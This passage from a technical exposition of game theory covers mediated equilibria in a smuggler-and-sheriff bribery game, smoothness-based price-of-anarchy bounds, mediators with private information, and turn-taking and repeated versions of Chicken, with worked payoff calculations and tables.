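| 1 | 0 | inspects | 29/79 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | accepts | 16/79 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | accepts | 17/79 | 3 | 2 |
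| 3 | 2 | accepts | 17/79 | 13 | 2 |

The average payoffs are 3.89 for the smuggler and 1.43 for the sheriff, so welfare is 5.32.

The sheriff is willing to accept a bribe when told to, because it equals the average fine that an inspection would bring. A bribe of 1 comes with one item, which would bring a fine of 1. A bribe of 2 comes with one or three items, equally likely, so the average fine would be 2.

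Direct calculation also shows why the smuggler obeys. Suppose the sheriff plans to accept no bribe in the first case and only the bribe shown in the table in each of the others. A smuggler told to load one item gets 86/62, or 1.39, on average by obeying. A smuggler who loads three items instead has to guess which bribe will work. An offer of 2 works in 17 of 62 cases and an offer of 1 in 16 of 62, and either offer also yields exactly 86/62 on average.

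The bribe therefore acts as a code that only an obedient smuggler knows. But it also has to be large enough for the sheriff to forgo the fine, which limits the possible codes and makes them easier to guess. The sheriff will not accept 0 for a cargo known to contain goods, and will accept 1 only for a single item. To deter guessing, the mediator has to keep cargoes small and have the sheriff inspect 37% of the time.

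### Two rounds: a separate code

With a second round, the smuggler can send the code as the first bribe, which costs nothing, and make the real payment in the last round. In the best plan that Farina and colleagues describe, the smuggler loads one or three items with equal probability. The mediator then names a first bribe of 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The smuggler sends it, then offers 2 in the last round, and the sheriff accepts. The smuggler gets 3 or 13, for an average of 8, and the sheriff always gets 2. Total payoff rises from 5.32 to 10.

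The sheriff's instructions say to accept only if the first bribe was the right code, and otherwise to inspect whatever the last offer is. A smuggler who was told to load one item but loads three has to guess. The best guess is right with probability 3/8 and gives

(3/8) · 13 − (5/8) · 3 = 3,

the same as obeying. Loading nothing in the hope of a false accusation pays at most 1.

Unlike the company in the job game, the sheriff learns nothing about the cargo from a correct code, because each code has the same probability whether the smuggler carries one item or three. A wrong code shows only that the smuggler has disobeyed. If the sheriff then expects to find more than two items, he has good reason to inspect, so the threat of inspection can be credible.

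In a simpler plan with the same average payoffs, the smuggler always loads two items and the three codes are equally likely. The smuggler gets 8 by obeying, but 13/3 − 2, or about 2.33, by loading three items and guessing the code.

### How many codes are enough

The smuggler sends one of b + 1 possible bribes in each of the r − 1 early rounds, so there are (b + 1)^(r−1) possible codes. Each extra round multiplies the number of codes by b + 1 and makes the code harder to guess.

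Farina and colleagues calculated the best EFCE for several cargo limits. With a top bribe of 2, the smuggler and the sheriff receive the payoffs below. The Nash totals were calculated directly.

| Cargo limit | Nash welfare | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.00, 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 2.28, 1.26 | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 |
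| 10 | 0.82 | 1.76, 0.93 | 7.26, 1.82 | 8.00, 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.59, 0.77 | 6.65, 1.66 | 8.00, 2.00 |

With one round, raising the cargo limit from 2 to 5 cuts welfare from 10 to 3.54. An option can lower welfare even if nobody uses it, because the mediator has to make it unattractive. With the higher limit, a smuggler told to load two items could load five and offer the same bribe. The sheriff would respond by inspecting more often, which hurts both players.

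The plan with equally likely codes explains when extra rounds solve this problem. The smuggler loads b items, offers b in the last round and gets 4b. With K codes, a smuggler who loads n items and guesses gets

(1/K)(5n − b) − (1 − 1/K)n = [n(6 − K) − b]/K.

A smuggler who guesses the code gains 5 per item if right and loses 1 per item if wrong. With b = 2 and two rounds, there are K = 3 codes, so guessing with n items gains n on average before the bribe. The plan works only if this gain is at most 8, so it works with a cargo limit of 5 but not 10. With three rounds, K is 9 and guessing always loses money on average. Six codes are enough for any cargo limit, because a one-in-six chance only breaks even before the smuggler pays the bribe.

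If there are too few codes to deter guessing, the mediator can include cases in which no code works. With a limit of 10 and two rounds, loading ten items and guessing would give the smuggler 9.33, more than the 8 from obeying. If no code works one time in seven, both choices give the smuggler 6.57, and welfare is 8.57. The best EFCE reaches a welfare of 9.08, so it must use a more complicated plan.

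With a top bribe of 1, each early round doubles the number of codes instead of tripling it, so the players need more rounds. The total payoffs are:

| Cargo limit | Nash | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.84 | 4.62 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.69 | 3.84 | 5 |

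The formula matches this pattern too. Two codes are enough for a limit of 2, four for a limit of 8, and eight for any limit. With one round and a limit of 10 or 20, the total payoff with a mediator equals the Nash total to two decimal places.

### Why welfare stops rising

Once there are enough codes, further rounds do not raise the total payoff. Farina and colleagues observed that it never exceeded 5 with a top bribe of 1, or 10 with a top bribe of 2, and suspected that these limits depend on v, p and s. The exact limit is vb/p, where b is the top bribe. The sheriff could inspect every cargo and collect p per item, so the accepted bribes must be worth at least as much as the fines the sheriff gives up. On average, then, at most b/p items can get through, each worth v.

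This limit stays at vb/p as long as b is at least s, because a smuggler with an empty cargo would rather offer nothing. If smugglers with empty cargoes also offered bribes, the limit could be higher, because the risk of paying compensation would make the sheriff more willing to accept a bribe.

The argument no longer holds if the smuggler must commit to the whole plan before play, as in an NFCCE. With a cargo limit of 10 and a top bribe of 2, the mediator can have the smuggler load ten items with probability 3/11 and nothing otherwise, but pay the bribe of 2 every time. A sheriff who always inspected would average (3 · 10 − 8)/11 = 2, no more than the bribe. Welfare is 150/11, which accounts for the 13.64 that Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm found.

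With enough rounds, the best EFCE has a total payoff of 5b, where b is the top bribe. This is more than 6b times the Nash total whenever the cargo limit is above b, so the ratio grows without limit as b increases. With a cargo limit of 10 and three rounds, the best EFCE has a total payoff of 10 when the top bribe is 2 and 15 when it is 3. These totals are about 12 and 18 times the Nash total of 0.82.

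### Changing the penalties

Farina and colleagues also varied the fine and the compensation separately, with a cargo limit of 10, a top bribe of 2 and two rounds of bargaining. The effects were sometimes abrupt, and a change that seemed to favour a player could hurt them.

Raising the fine at first increases the sheriff's payoff, but above about 2 per item the payoff starts to fall, and from about 2.5 the sheriff gets nothing. This is probably because, once the fine is above 2, the fine for even one item exceeds the largest bribe. The sheriff will then accept a bribe only if the cargo might be empty, but a smuggler with an empty cargo has little reason to pay.

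Raising the compensation for a false accusation from 10 to 100 helps both players, including the sheriff who would have to pay it. Farina and colleagues suggest this is because the smuggler becomes willing to carry more and so pay more in bribes. At still higher levels, the sheriff loses the leverage to demand bribes because threatening to inspect is too costly.

### Keeping the code secret

In an NFCE, the smuggler would know the code before loading and could still send it after loading ten items. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* notes that NFCE payoffs therefore equal Nash payoffs in its three versions of the game. The entire gain in those versions comes from giving recommendations move by move.

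As in the job game, asking the smuggler for a report does not help, because the smuggler can lie. If the smuggler could stay silent but not lie, the mediator could achieve a welfare of 10 in a single round by telling the sheriff to accept a bribe of 2 only after the smuggler reports two items.

Farina and colleagues suggest that cryptography could keep each recommendation hidden until the player reaches the right information set. But encryption alone is not enough in this game, because something has to verify the cargo before releasing the code, and the sheriff can check it only by inspecting.

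## How bad correlated play can be: price-of-anarchy bounds

Adding a mediator enlarges the set of equilibria, which can introduce worse outcomes as well as better ones. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, the worst Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 5, while the worst correlated equilibrium has a total of 4. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the worst equilibrium total, therefore rises from 8/5 to 2.

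In many games, though, the same bound on the price of anarchy holds for all these concepts. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) traces this to a single inequality, called smoothness.

### The smoothness condition

Suppose players want low costs. Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost at outcome s, and let C(s) be the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

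Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

Each term on the left is one player's cost after switching from s to their part of s* while everyone else stays at s. In applications, s* is the outcome with the lowest total cost. Small values of λ and μ mean that the other players' behaviour at s cannot make the switching player's cost very high.

If μ is below 1, every coarse correlated equilibrium of a smooth game costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times as much as the best outcome. To prove this, let E stand for the average over the outcomes that the mediator draws. Then

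E[C(s)] = Σ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · E[C(s)].

The first inequality holds because no player in a coarse correlated equilibrium would gain by committing to the fixed action s*ᵢ. The second is the smoothness condition, averaged over the mediator's draws. Moving μ · E[C(s)] to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives the bound, which also covers every Nash and correlated equilibrium because these are coarse correlated equilibria.

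The proof uses only one deviation per player, which the player could choose before hearing any recommendation, so it works regardless of what players could infer from their recommendations. Proofs that work only for Nash equilibria often use additional deviations chosen to suit the particular equilibrium.

### Linear congestion games

In a linear congestion game, a facility with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are at least zero. A player may need several facilities at once. The smoothness proof for these games uses an inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found for whole numbers y and z:

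y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

It can fail for fractions, such as y = 1 and z = 1.5, but facilities have whole numbers of users.

Take a facility with z users at s and y users at s*. When one of those y players switches alone to their part of s*, the facility has at most z + 1 users. Added over the y separate switches, its cost to them is at most y(a(z + 1) + b). By the inequality, this is no more than

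(5/3) · y(ay + b) + (1/3) · z(az + b).

These two terms are 5/3 of the facility's total cost at s* and 1/3 of its total cost at s. Adding these terms over all facilities shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is therefore (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

A three-player game reaches this limit. It has six facilities, each of which costs every user 1 for each person using it. Each player has a short route and a long one:

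| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | u₁, v₁ | u₂, v₂, v₃ |
| **Player 2** | u₂, v₂ | u₃, v₃, v₁ |
| **Player 3** | u₃, v₃ | u₁, v₁, v₂ |

If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a facility, and the total cost is 6. If everyone takes the long route, each u has one user and each v has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. A player who switched to the short route would be the second user of a u and the third user of a v, for the same cost of 5, so the long routes are a Nash equilibrium. Their total cost is 5/2 times that of the best outcome, and no advice from a mediator that players would still follow could lead to a higher total.

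The bound rises gradually if players tolerate slightly bad advice. Suppose each player's average cost is at most 1 + ε times their cost from always playing their best fixed action. Roughgarden's general formula then gives a bound of 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for linear congestion games. If players tolerate costs up to 10% higher (ε = 0.1), the bound is about 2.89.

### When the worst cases are the same

Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if its pure Nash equilibria come arbitrarily close to the best bound that smoothness can give. In a tight class, the worst-case ratio is the same for pure Nash, mixed Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. He proved that congestion games are tight for any set of cost functions that are non-negative and never fall as more people use a facility.

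In a tight class, correlation therefore does not make the worst case worse, but it can still improve the best case. In the three-player congestion game, for example, a mediator reduces the lowest equilibrium cost from 76 to 72.

Within a single game, the worst correlated equilibrium can be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. Bradonjić and colleagues note that equal bounds for a whole class of games do not determine the price of mediation, which compares these two equilibria.

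Chicken shows how this can happen. For payoffs, with W as the total payoff, the smoothness condition becomes

Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s),

and it guarantees at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total. The condition only has to hold for one best outcome s*, which here is that both drivers swerve. The left-hand side is 8 if both drivers swerve at s, 5 if one dares and 2 if both dare. By direct calculation, the best choice is λ = 1/4 and μ = −1/2, which guarantees half of 8. The worst correlated equilibrium has exactly this total of 4, while the worst Nash equilibrium stays above it.

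Some classes of games are not tight. Suppose players each choose one facility from the same list, and costs are linear. The worst pure Nash equilibrium costs at most 4/3 times as much as the best outcome, but mixed equilibria can be worse. In Roughgarden's example, four players choose among six facilities, and each player's cost is the number of players using the same facility. In a pure equilibrium, they all choose different facilities, so each has a cost of 1. In the mixed equilibrium where they choose uniformly at random, each has an expected cost of 1.5. Correlated equilibria are no worse than the worst mixed equilibrium, because the price of mediation in these games is 1.

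In other classes of games, only coarse correlated equilibria have a worse limit. Roughgarden's example is congestion games in which players can split their traffic among several routes. Local smoothness, a weaker form of smoothness that compares only nearby outcomes, gives the exact limit for correlated equilibria in these games but does not generally apply to coarse correlated equilibria.

Smoothness can also fail completely. In some network formation games, players choose which links to build, and everyone has an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Combining one player's links from a good network with everyone else's links from another may leave the network disconnected. The left-hand side of the smoothness condition is then infinite, even if both original networks have finite costs.

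A smoothness bound also limits how much a mediator can help. The best correlated equilibrium is no better than the best outcome, and the best Nash equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium, so the mediation value cannot exceed the price of anarchy. If the mediation value is unbounded across a family of games, as it is for the two-player games with a jackpot, then no single choice of λ and μ gives a finite smoothness bound for the whole family.

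### Why bounds are harder to prove for game trees

The smoothness proof also works for the strategic form of a game tree, where each strategy is a complete plan. The coarse correlated equilibria of that form are the NFCCEs. Farina and colleagues proved that every EFCE is an NFCCE, so a smoothness bound for the strategic form also covers every EFCE.

Such a bound is difficult to obtain because it must also cover equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 1, or invest. After an investment, player 2 can share the proceeds, which gives both players 100, or destroy them, which gives both players 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to stay out and for player 2 to plan to destroy any investment. The total payoff is then 2, compared with 200 in the best outcome. Replacing 100 with larger numbers makes the ratio as large as we like.

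An EFCE can include this threat even though player 2 would not want to carry it out, just as it can include the reluctant guards' threat against the thief. So there is no general price-of-anarchy bound for EFCE in game trees without further assumptions about the game.

Timing creates another problem, because the smoothness proof requires a fixed plan for deviating that the bidder could commit to at the start. In a series of auctions, a bidder may want to bid as usual until a particular item comes up and only then deviate, which makes the deviation depend on the bidder's usual strategy.

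*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) uses a smoothness condition in which a player's deviation can depend on that player's own action. If an auction or similar mechanism meets this condition with parameters λ and μ, and players can withdraw, every correlated equilibrium achieves at least λ/max{μ, 1} of the best possible welfare. This μ equals Roughgarden's μ plus one. The guarantee holds for mechanisms run one after another, but it does not generally extend to coarse correlated equilibria.

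An EFCE need not be a correlated equilibrium of the strategic form, so this theorem does not automatically cover it either. But by definition, no player in an EFCE can gain by following recommendations up to some information set and then switching to a fixed plan. A proof that used only these deviations would also cover EFCE.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) applies smoothness to game trees with one forgetful player. It treats the player's information sets as separate agents who choose independently. If the game is smooth, λ and μ limit how much the player loses when these agents reach a poor equilibrium instead of the best overall strategy. This bound applies to game trees, but it concerns coordination between one player's own decisions, with no mediator.

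Some bounds do cover EFCE for a simple kind of game tree, in which a chance move gives each player some private information and each player then acts once without seeing the others' actions.

### Private information and diminishing returns

In games of incomplete information, a player's type is their private information. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses an action for each type they might have. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, showed that smoothness bounds can extend to these equilibria if the players' types are independent, but that no general extension exists if types are correlated.

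*The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) studies the effect of adding a mediator. Its games generalise Vetta's utility games, such as the one with two food trucks, by giving players private types. Social value is submodular, so an action adds less when others have already done more. In a basic utility game, each player's payoff equals the social value they add. In the broader class of valid utility games, a payoff may be larger, but the payoffs cannot total more than the social value.

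When everyone knows all the types, valid utility games are smooth with λ = μ = 1, provided that extra actions never lower social value. Adding the players' actions from the best outcome s* to any outcome s, one at a time, brings the social value W to at least W(s*), so the additions together contribute at least W(s*) − W(s). Because of diminishing returns, each player would add at least as much by switching alone to their action in s* as that action adds in the sequence. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the best social value.

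With private types, the result depends on what the mediator knows. Fujii divides the social value in equilibrium by the highest possible social value, so his ratios are at most 1 and higher is better. The highest possible value assumes that someone who knows every type chooses all the actions. The table gives the guarantees for games with n players:

| What the mediator knows | Best equilibrium, independent types | Worst equilibrium, independent types | Best equilibrium, correlated types |
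|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the types, or no mediator | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 | 1/2 | proportional to 1/√n |
| What players report | between 0.63 and 0.8 | 1/2 | at most 0.8 |
| The true types | 1 | between 0.32 and 0.44 | 1 |

The best-equilibrium figures apply to basic utility games, and the worst-equilibrium figures apply to valid utility games. When types are correlated, the worst-case guarantee is proportional to 1/√n in every row.

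The first row includes EFCE, which here means that each player hears only the action for their actual type. The second row covers communication equilibria, in which players must be willing to report their types honestly and to obey the mediator. The third row covers Bayesian solutions, in which the mediator knows or can verify the types, so players only have to be willing to obey.

### What a mediator can do with better information

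A volunteering game illustrates the figure of 1 − 1/e. Suppose there are 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 tasks, and each volunteer is able to do only about 14 of the tasks, selected at random. Social value is the number of tasks that get done. Someone who knew every volunteer's abilities could almost always give each volunteer a different task. But if volunteers know only their own abilities, Fujii's calculation implies that even the best set of strategies leaves about 36% of the tasks undone, because some volunteers choose the same task.

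In a basic utility game, the set of strategies with the highest average social value is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A mediator who knows nothing about the players' types cannot improve on it, because any plan drawn in advance is a lottery over sets of strategies, and its average social value cannot exceed that of the best set.

By direct reasoning, the mediator can solve the problem in this example by asking the volunteers what they can do, if they may also stay at home. It ranks them at random and goes down the list, accepting each volunteer if that person and everyone already accepted can all have separate tasks. This gets as many tasks done as possible. Accepted volunteers receive the highest available payoff, so they have no reason to lie. Rejected volunteers cannot gain by lying either, because higher-ranked volunteers will take every task a rejected volunteer can do, whatever that person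 reports.

A mediator who asks players for their types can help even more when those types are correlated. In an example based on Fujii's, 10,000 players each receive a ticket with 100 numbers. The players' numbers all differ at one secret position and are identical at every other position. Each player chooses one position, and social value is the number of different position-and-number pairs chosen. If everyone chooses the secret position, social value is 10,000. But players can't learn anything about that position from their own tickets, so without shared information the average social value is at most 200. A mediator who sees several tickets can identify the secret position, and players have no reason to lie about their tickets because choosing that position gives each of them the highest possible payoff.

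Reports do not help when a player wants the same recommendation whatever the truth is. In Fujii's example for the figure of 4/5, with concrete numbers added here, vendor 1 is equally likely to be at a beach with 200 customers or at a kiosk with one, and only vendor 1 knows which. Vendor 2 can take a route that serves both places or go to a park with 100 customers. Each vendor's payoff is the number of customers whom only they serve.

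If vendor 1 is at the kiosk, vendor 2 should take the route, and together they serve 201 people. If vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2 should go to the park, and they serve 300, for an average of 250.5. But vendor 1 always wants vendor 2 to go to the park, and would give whichever report made that more likely. The mediator must therefore recommend the park equally often after either report, so vendor 2 learns nothing about where vendor 1 is from the advice. The route then adds 100.5 customers on average and the park adds 100, so vendor 2 takes the route. They always serve 201 people, about 80% of the best average.

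A mediator who can check vendor 1's location can achieve the full 250.5. More generally, a mediator who knows the types can achieve the optimum in every basic utility game by recommending the actions with the highest social value for each combination of types. These actions form a Nash equilibrium of the game with those types, so no player can gain by disobeying, even one who knows everyone's type.

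A mediator with this information can also do more harm. Fujii gives an example with n tasks and two groups of n/2 workers. Each worker in the first group can do only one task, chosen at random. Workers in the second group can do any task, and they take all the credit when they share a task with someone from the first group. The mediator pairs workers across the two groups and tells each member of the second group to do their partner's task.

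The second group then completes no additional tasks. For large n, the workers complete about 39% of the tasks, compared with 89% in the best arrangement, a ratio of about 0.44. Workers in the second group are still willing to obey because each learns only where their own partner is from the recommendation. Everyone else is equally likely to be at any task, so all tasks look equally crowded.

This plan fails if the mediator has to rely on reports. A worker in the first group could report a false task, which would send their partner elsewhere and might let the worker take the credit for their real task. The option to lie therefore prevents some harmful plans as well as some helpful ones.

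Fujii's proof that communication equilibria achieve at least half of the best social value relies on a player's option to misreport their type to the mediator. In the proof, a player imagines types for all the others, takes the action that would be best for society given those types, and reports a random type to the mediator. If types are independent, the mediator's advice to the other players is then independent of this player's true type, and the smoothness argument works as before. When the mediator sees the true types, a player cannot remove this dependence, and the proof guarantees only half of what players could achieve using their own information. This half is at least 0.63/2, or about 0.32, of the best social value.

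The two-group example is a valid utility game but not a basic one, because the second group gets credit for tasks that would have been done anyway. Fujii leaves open whether a mediator who knows the types can push social value below half the maximum in basic utility games with independent types.

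## What turn-taking and repetition do to the gap

In the investment game, player 2's threat to destroy any investment keeps player 1 out and holds the total payoff at 2. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every position where the rest of the tree is a game in its own right, including positions that nobody reaches. After an investment, player 2 gets 100 by sharing and 0 by destroying, so player 2 shares, player 1 invests, and the total is 200.

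When players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria. It starts with the last player's best move at each position, then finds the previous player's best move given those replies, and so on back to the start. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, applied this idea to games that researchers usually treat as simultaneous. Their sequential price of anarchy is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium when the players choose in turn. If the totals are costs instead of payoffs, the ratio is inverted.

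### When moving in turn helps

Suppose three firms each choose one of two machines, and the users of a machine split its cost equally. One machine costs 1.2 and the other costs 3. If the firms choose simultaneously, all three using the expensive machine is a Nash equilibrium, because each pays 1 and would pay 1.2 if it switched alone.

If the firms choose in turn, this cannot happen:

- Firm 3 joins the expensive machine only if both other firms are already there. Otherwise the cheap one costs it at most 0.6.
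- Firm 2 therefore always chooses the cheap machine, because firm 3 will follow.
- Firm 1 knows this and also chooses the cheap machine.

Each firm pays 0.4, and the total cost falls from 3 to 1.2.

With n players, the worst Nash equilibrium of such a cost-sharing game can cost n times as much as the best outcome. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that when players move in turn and there are no ties, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this lowers the maximum ratio from 10 to 2.93. One machine has the lowest cost per head when everyone who can use it shares it. Those players all choose it, because each expects the later ones to join. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining players and machines.

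Ties can undo most of this improvement. Paes Leme and colleagues state that their bound holds even with ties, but *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) reports a later result by Bilò and others that contradicts this. With ties, the ratio for ten players can be at least 8.07.

### When moving in turn hurts

In congestion games, the effect depends on the number of players. The table gives worst-case ratios when each facility's cost per user rises linearly:

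| Players | Simultaneous play, worst Nash equilibrium | Play in turn, worst subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | more than 2.55 |
| n, for large n | 2.5 | at least proportional to √n |

De Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players*, proved the figures for two and three players moving in turn. For three players, they showed that only two actions of the first player, three of the second and seven of the third need to be considered, so a linear program with 4,095 possible facilities covers every worst case.

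The paper's two-player example, with slightly altered costs to remove ties, has three servers. Player 1 can use server A or B, and player 2 can use B or C. Each player's cost is the number of players on their server multiplied by 1 at A, 0.99 at B or 1.97 at C. The best outcome puts player 1 at A and player 2 at B, for a total cost of 1.99. But if player 1 moves first, they choose B. Player 2 then chooses C at a cost of 1.97, because sharing B would cost 1.98, and the total is 2.96.

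Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, so moving first lets player 1 choose the one with the lower total payoff. If player 2 moves first, player 2 takes B, player 1 takes A, and the total is 1.99.

Turn-taking can also lead to an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In an example by Correa and colleagues, two drivers travel between the same two places. A direct road costs 4 per user. The other routes go through a junction, which drivers can reach by a road costing 1 per user or a parallel one costing 2 per user. Two branches leave the junction, each with one stretch that costs 1 per user. A free link lets a driver use both stretches, one after the other.

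The best outcome has the drivers on different roads to the junction and different branches beyond it, for a total cost of 2 + 3 = 5. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But if driver 1 moves first, driver 1 can take the lower-cost road and then both branches, at a cost of 3. Every route through the junction would then cost driver 2 at least 4, so driver 2 takes the direct road, and the total is 7. If driver 1 used only one branch, driver 2 would join driver 1 on the lower-cost road, raising driver 1's cost from 2 to 3.

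So driver 1 congests a second stretch only to keep driver 2 away. The ratio of 7/5 is the worst possible for two drivers with the same start and destination, compared with 8/5 for Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

For games with many drivers, Correa and colleagues construct subgame-perfect equilibria in which most drivers use far more stretches than they need. If a driver refuses to do this, later drivers crowd onto the stretches that driver has chosen. This punishment is credible because it leaves the later drivers no worse off than their alternatives would. The construction depends on how drivers break ties, and the same networks also have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost.

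### A mediator in a turn-taking game

All these ratios compare subgame-perfect play with the best possible outcome, not with correlated play, so they don't measure what a mediator could add. In the cost-sharing example, a mediator couldn't improve on the best Nash equilibrium even in simultaneous play, because that equilibrium already puts everyone at the cheap machine.

In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, turn-taking closes the gap without raising welfare. If driver 2 sees driver 1's choice before moving, driver 2 dares after a swerve and swerves after a dare, for a total of 6 either way. No mediator can persuade driver 2 to do otherwise, so the best EFCE also totals 6. In simultaneous play, the mediator could reach 20/3 only by leaving a driver unsure of the other's action.

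In other turn-taking games, a mediator helps even though the players see every move. Suppose a backer can keep 2, leaving a producer with nothing, or finance a show. The producer then chooses a modest show, which gives the backer 5 and the producer 3, or a lavish one, which gives the backer 0 and the producer 20. Finally, the backer can cancel the show, leaving both with 0.

By direct calculation, the best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 8. The backer finances the show only if a modest show is likely enough, and the producer chooses a modest show only if the backer would usually cancel a lavish one. A mediator can recommend a modest show with probability 0.4 and a lavish one with probability 0.6, revealing the choice only after the backer has paid. The backer then expects 0.4 · 5 = 2, the same as from keeping the money. If the producer switches from a modest show to a lavish one, the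 mediator tells the backer to cancel it, and the backer loses nothing by doing so. The total payoff is 0.4 · 8 + 0.6 · 20 = 15.2, nearly twice the Nash total.

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) studies a broad class of such games, in which two players move one at a time, chance may affect what happens next, and both see everything. The paper assumes that when one player disobeys, the other then does whatever hurts that player most. This loses no generality for EFCE, because EFCE allows threats that nobody would carry out.

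The most that a player can get by disobeying then depends only on the current position, not on how the players got there. The best EFCE is the plan with the highest total payoff among those in which each player, on hearing a recommendation, expects at least that much from obeying. In the backer's game, the backer must expect at least 2 at the start, and the producer must expect at least 0. Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal plan, but no general limit on how far its total can exceed that of the best Nash equilibrium.

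### Endless Chicken

When players meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other without a mediator. Suppose two drivers play Chicken forever and see every past move. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is the discount factor. They agree to swerve every round. If one dares, that driver must swerve in every later round while the other dares.

Daring gains the offender 1 immediately, since 5 replaces 4. It then costs 3 in every later round, since 1 replaces 4. Those losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) at the time of the decision, so obeying is best if

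1 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/4.

Welfare is then 8 per round, the highest possible, and the gap is zero. The punishment is credible because it repeats a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the driver who carries it out gets 5 each round. No harsher punishment exists, because any driver can guarantee at least 1 per round by swerving.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible, and it depends on whether the others can coordinate in secret. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) explain in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that if players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that some joint plan can produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff.

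Repetition can therefore achieve more than a one-shot mediator, because players can punish deviations in later rounds. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, a mediator cannot raise the total above 2, because each player always does better by defecting. If the game repeats forever, the players can take turns defecting alone, for a total of 6 per round, and switch to permanent mutual defection if anyone breaks the pattern. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 6 in the next round, and so on. By direct calculation, obeying is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/5.

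### Short games and impatient players

When the drivers know which round is last, no later punishment can deter them from daring in it. In two rounds of Chicken without discounting, playing a pure equilibrium twice gives a total of 6 + 6 = 12. Swerving together in round 1 and playing the mixed equilibrium in round 2 gives 8 + 5 = 13. If one driver dares in round 1 instead, the other dares in round 2 and the first swerves. The driver who dared first then gets 5 + 1 = 6, less than the 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 from following the plan.

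The drivers have to accept the mixed equilibrium's lower total in round 2. If they planned a pure equilibrium instead, the driver due to get only 1 in round 2 would lose nothing in that round by daring in round 1. Direct calculation shows that no other Nash equilibrium, including those with random choices in round 1, has a total above 13.

A mediator can have both drivers swerve in round 1 and use the three-card lottery in round 2, for a total of 8 + 20/3 = 44/3. Obeying in round 1 gives each driver 4 + 10/3 = 22/3 on average, again more than the 6 from daring. No mediator can do better, because the drivers' combined payoff is at most 8 in round 1 and 20/3 in round 2.

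The same reasoning extends to longer games. With T rounds, where T is at least 2, the best Nash total is 8T − 3 and the best total with a mediator is 8T − 4/3:

| Rounds | Best Nash total | Best total with a mediator | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 13 | 14.67 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 77 | 78.67 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 797 | 798.67 | 1.67 | 1.002 |

A second round makes the gap larger, even as a ratio. After that, the difference stays at 5/3, and the ratio falls towards 1.

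Impatience has a similar effect in the endless game. If δ is below 1/4, the two drivers never swerve in the same round of a pure-strategy equilibrium. Each would give up the immediate gain from daring only if they expected to average more than 4 per later round, and they cannot both do so because their combined average is at most 8. Welfare in such an equilibrium is therefore at most 6 per round.

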